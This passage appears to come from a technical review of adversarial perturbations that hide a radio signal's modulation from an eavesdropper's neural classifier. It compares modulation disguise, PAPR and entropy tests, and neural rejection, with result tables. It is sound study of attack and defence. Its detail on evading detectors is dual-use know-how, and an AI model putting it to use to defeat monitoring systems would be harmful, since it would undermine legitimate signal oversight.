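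Neither version restricts the perturbation's spectrum, so an error term that penalizes harm to Bob can push the perturbation into frequencies that his filter removes, as happened with DelVecchio and colleagues' network. An attacker could add the same term to SFAA, but the perturbation would then have to stay in-band and affect Eve's classification more than Bob's symbol decisions. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

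### Changing the modulation instead

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, argue that perturbations inevitably affect the intended receiver's bit error rate and have only a limited effect on classifiers that use expert features. They support the second claim with neither a test nor a citation. Maroto and colleagues had already reduced a cumulant-based classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to chance. Hameed and colleagues tested a decision tree with expert features, and under attack it was usually less accurate than the neural network. This may be partly because the tree was a weaker classifier to begin with, but neither result suggests that expert features are safe.

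Wang and Wang's method disguises the number of points in the constellation. To make QPSK look like 16QAM, the transmitter replaces each QPSK symbol with one of the four 16QAM points in the same quadrant, chosen at random. The intended receiver knows the grouping and maps each point back to its QPSK symbol. When the transmitter chose the four points with equal probability, the signal had the statistics of real 16QAM, and the accuracy of four neural classifiers fell to zero as the SNR rose. Choosing them with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% lowered accuracy less.

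The disguise also has drawbacks for Bob, whose BER lies between those of ordinary QPSK and ordinary 16QAM and who needs a modified receiver. A disguise that instead uses fewer constellation points and symbols of varying length lowers his BER at high SNR but sends data more slowly. If Alice has several antennas and knows the channel to Bob, she can send simpler constellations that add up to the real one at his location, so his receiver doesn't need to change.

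Wang and Wang tested three expert-feature classifiers, but only against the multi-antenna method and with two candidate modulations. They didn't test adversarial perturbations on those classifiers, so the experiment doesn't support their claim that perturbations are weak against them. Their method does have the advantage of adding no out-of-band energy, because Alice changes the symbols before pulse shaping.

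### Peak power and classifier confidence

A perturbation that looks normal on a spectrum display may still change a signal's statistics. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tested one such statistic, the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), which is a recording's highest instantaneous power divided by its average power. Attenuation scales both equally, so the ratio doesn't depend on distance. Each modulation has its own typical distribution of PAPR, so values that don't fit the modulation the classifier reports suggest an attack.

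Clean signals were compared with FGSM-attacked signals, each 1,024 samples long, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both signals came from the same distribution.

| Modulation | Clean against attacked, 50 signals | Clean against clean, 50 signals | Clean against attacked, 200 signals |
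|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.000028 | 0.0044 | 0.0000000015 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.241 | 0.000061 |
| 8PSK | 0.000072 | 0.358 | 0.0000000002 |
| 16QAM | 0.241 | 0.508 | 0.0144 |

At the common threshold of 0.05, the test missed the attack on 16QAM with 50 signals but detected it with 200. It also raised a false alarm on clean BPSK with 50 signals (p = 0.0044), but not with 200 (p = 0.986).

Eve would need 50 or 200 recordings of one modulation, all of them attacked, for the test to reach these values. At eight million samples per second, 200 recordings take about 26 milliseconds, which is practical if Alice transmits continuously but not if she sends a single short burst. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020), a survey of machine learning for radio, notes that the PAPR test works with any classifier but that statistical tests add delay and so reduce the bandwidth a receiver can monitor in real time.

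Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's other test uses the classifier's confidence values. On clean signals, a trained network assigns nearly all its confidence to one modulation, while FGSM often spreads the confidence across several. They measured this spread with entropy and applied the same statistical test. With 50 BPSK signals, the p-value was about $10^{-22}$, far lower than with PAPR. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020) cautions that the method's effectiveness depends on the waveform and the channel.

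An attacker could defeat the confidence test by optimising the perturbation until the network assigns high confidence to a wrong class. FGSM can't do this because it takes only one step. SFAA takes 100 steps, so its confidence values might look more normal, but that would be due to the longer optimisation rather than to staying in band.

In-band energy might be easier to detect through PAPR, because if Eve filters the signal before the test, she removes part of an FGSM perturbation but almost none of an SFAA one, which can still alter the peaks. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller did not test any in-band attacks. Wang and Wang's disguise should pass the PAPR test when the four points are equally likely, because the signal then has the same peaks as the modulation that the classifier predicts.

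### Neural rejection

*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of neural rejection, which lets a classifier reject a signal instead of labeling it. A support vector machine takes the features from VT-CNN2's last layer and scores each modulation. If even the highest score is below a threshold, the receiver rejects the signal as adversarial. The method uses the last layer because an attack's effect grows as it passes through the network, while the effect of equally strong random noise doesn't grow in the same way.

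The network was trained with added noise and slightly softened labels, which give the right class a target of 0.909 instead of 1, to make it less overconfident. The threshold was set to reject 10% of the clean signals the system had classified correctly.

The attack was the fast gradient method (FGM), which scales the gradient itself instead of taking its sign. The attacker knew the whole system, including the threshold, and had to find a perturbation that changed the predicted modulation without causing a rejection. This is a stricter test than most defences for modulation classifiers have faced. All signals had an SNR of 10 dB. In the table, percentages are rounded to whole numbers, and a result is correct if the receiver either identified the right modulation or rejected the signal.

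| Modulation | PSR −20 dB: undefended / with rejection | PSR −10 dB: undefended / with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 2% / 31% | 0% / 2% |
| 8PSK | 1% / 54% | 0% / 6% |
| BPSK | 64% / 66% | 0% / 7% |
| 64QAM | 13% / 59% | 0% / 34% |
| CPFSK | 66% / 98% | 2% / 34% |
| GFSK | 74% / 89% | 1% / 36% |
| PAM4 | 86% / 83% | 37% / 46% |
| AM-SSB | 16% / 98% | 0% / 59% |
| AM-DSB | 61% / 86% | 21% / 61% |

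Rejection raised the average result over these nine modulations from 43% to 74% at the lower attack strength and from 7% to 32% at the higher one. It helped little with phase-shift signals under the stronger attack, where at least 93% of BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK signals received a wrong label and passed the check.

The score combines correct answers with rejections, so it doesn't show how often Eve learned the modulation. A rejection warns her that someone has tampered with the signal and saves her a futile attempt at decoding, but she doesn't learn the modulation type. An attack she detects can therefore still protect Alice's message for a while.

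The FGM perturbations had no frequency limit, so these results don't show how neural rejection would fare against an in-band attack. FGM should leak less than FGSM because it omits the sign operation, so it is a somewhat closer substitute for an in-band attack. To attack the system with SFAA, Alice would need to compute the gradient through the support vector machine and include the threshold in the loss.

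### Undetectable attacks without a detector

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, describe their attacks on autoencoder radios as undetectable. Four attackers, each with 16 antennas, transmit to four receivers. One network sets the attackers' power to limit the interference each causes at the receivers it isn't targeting. A generator then produces perturbations suited to the current channel.

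They measure undetectability by plotting the clean and attacked waveforms together and calculating the Euclidean distance between them. The square of this distance is the energy of the change, so the distance has the same weakness as the fitting difference. Their method had the smallest distance and the highest success rate of the six attacks they compared, but they didn't run a statistical test, a rejection system or any other detector on the received signals. They train the generator against a discriminator that classifies signals as clean or attacked, but they don't report how often the discriminator was right. Bahramali and colleagues had reported such a score for their generator five years earlier.

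The attackers' goal is also the opposite of Alice's, because an attack counts as successful only if the receiver decodes the message wrongly. A perturbation can therefore score well on both their measures and still be useless to Alice, who wants Bob to read the message.

Jiang and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues for one of the attacks in the comparison, but they describe that attack as using a Butterworth low-pass filter, whereas CrCu-SFAA sets the out-of-band frequency values to zero. They also simulate signals with only one value per symbol, which leaves no empty spectrum beside the signal for a perturbation to leak into. The attack's poorer results in this comparison are therefore not evidence against confining a perturbation to the signal's band.
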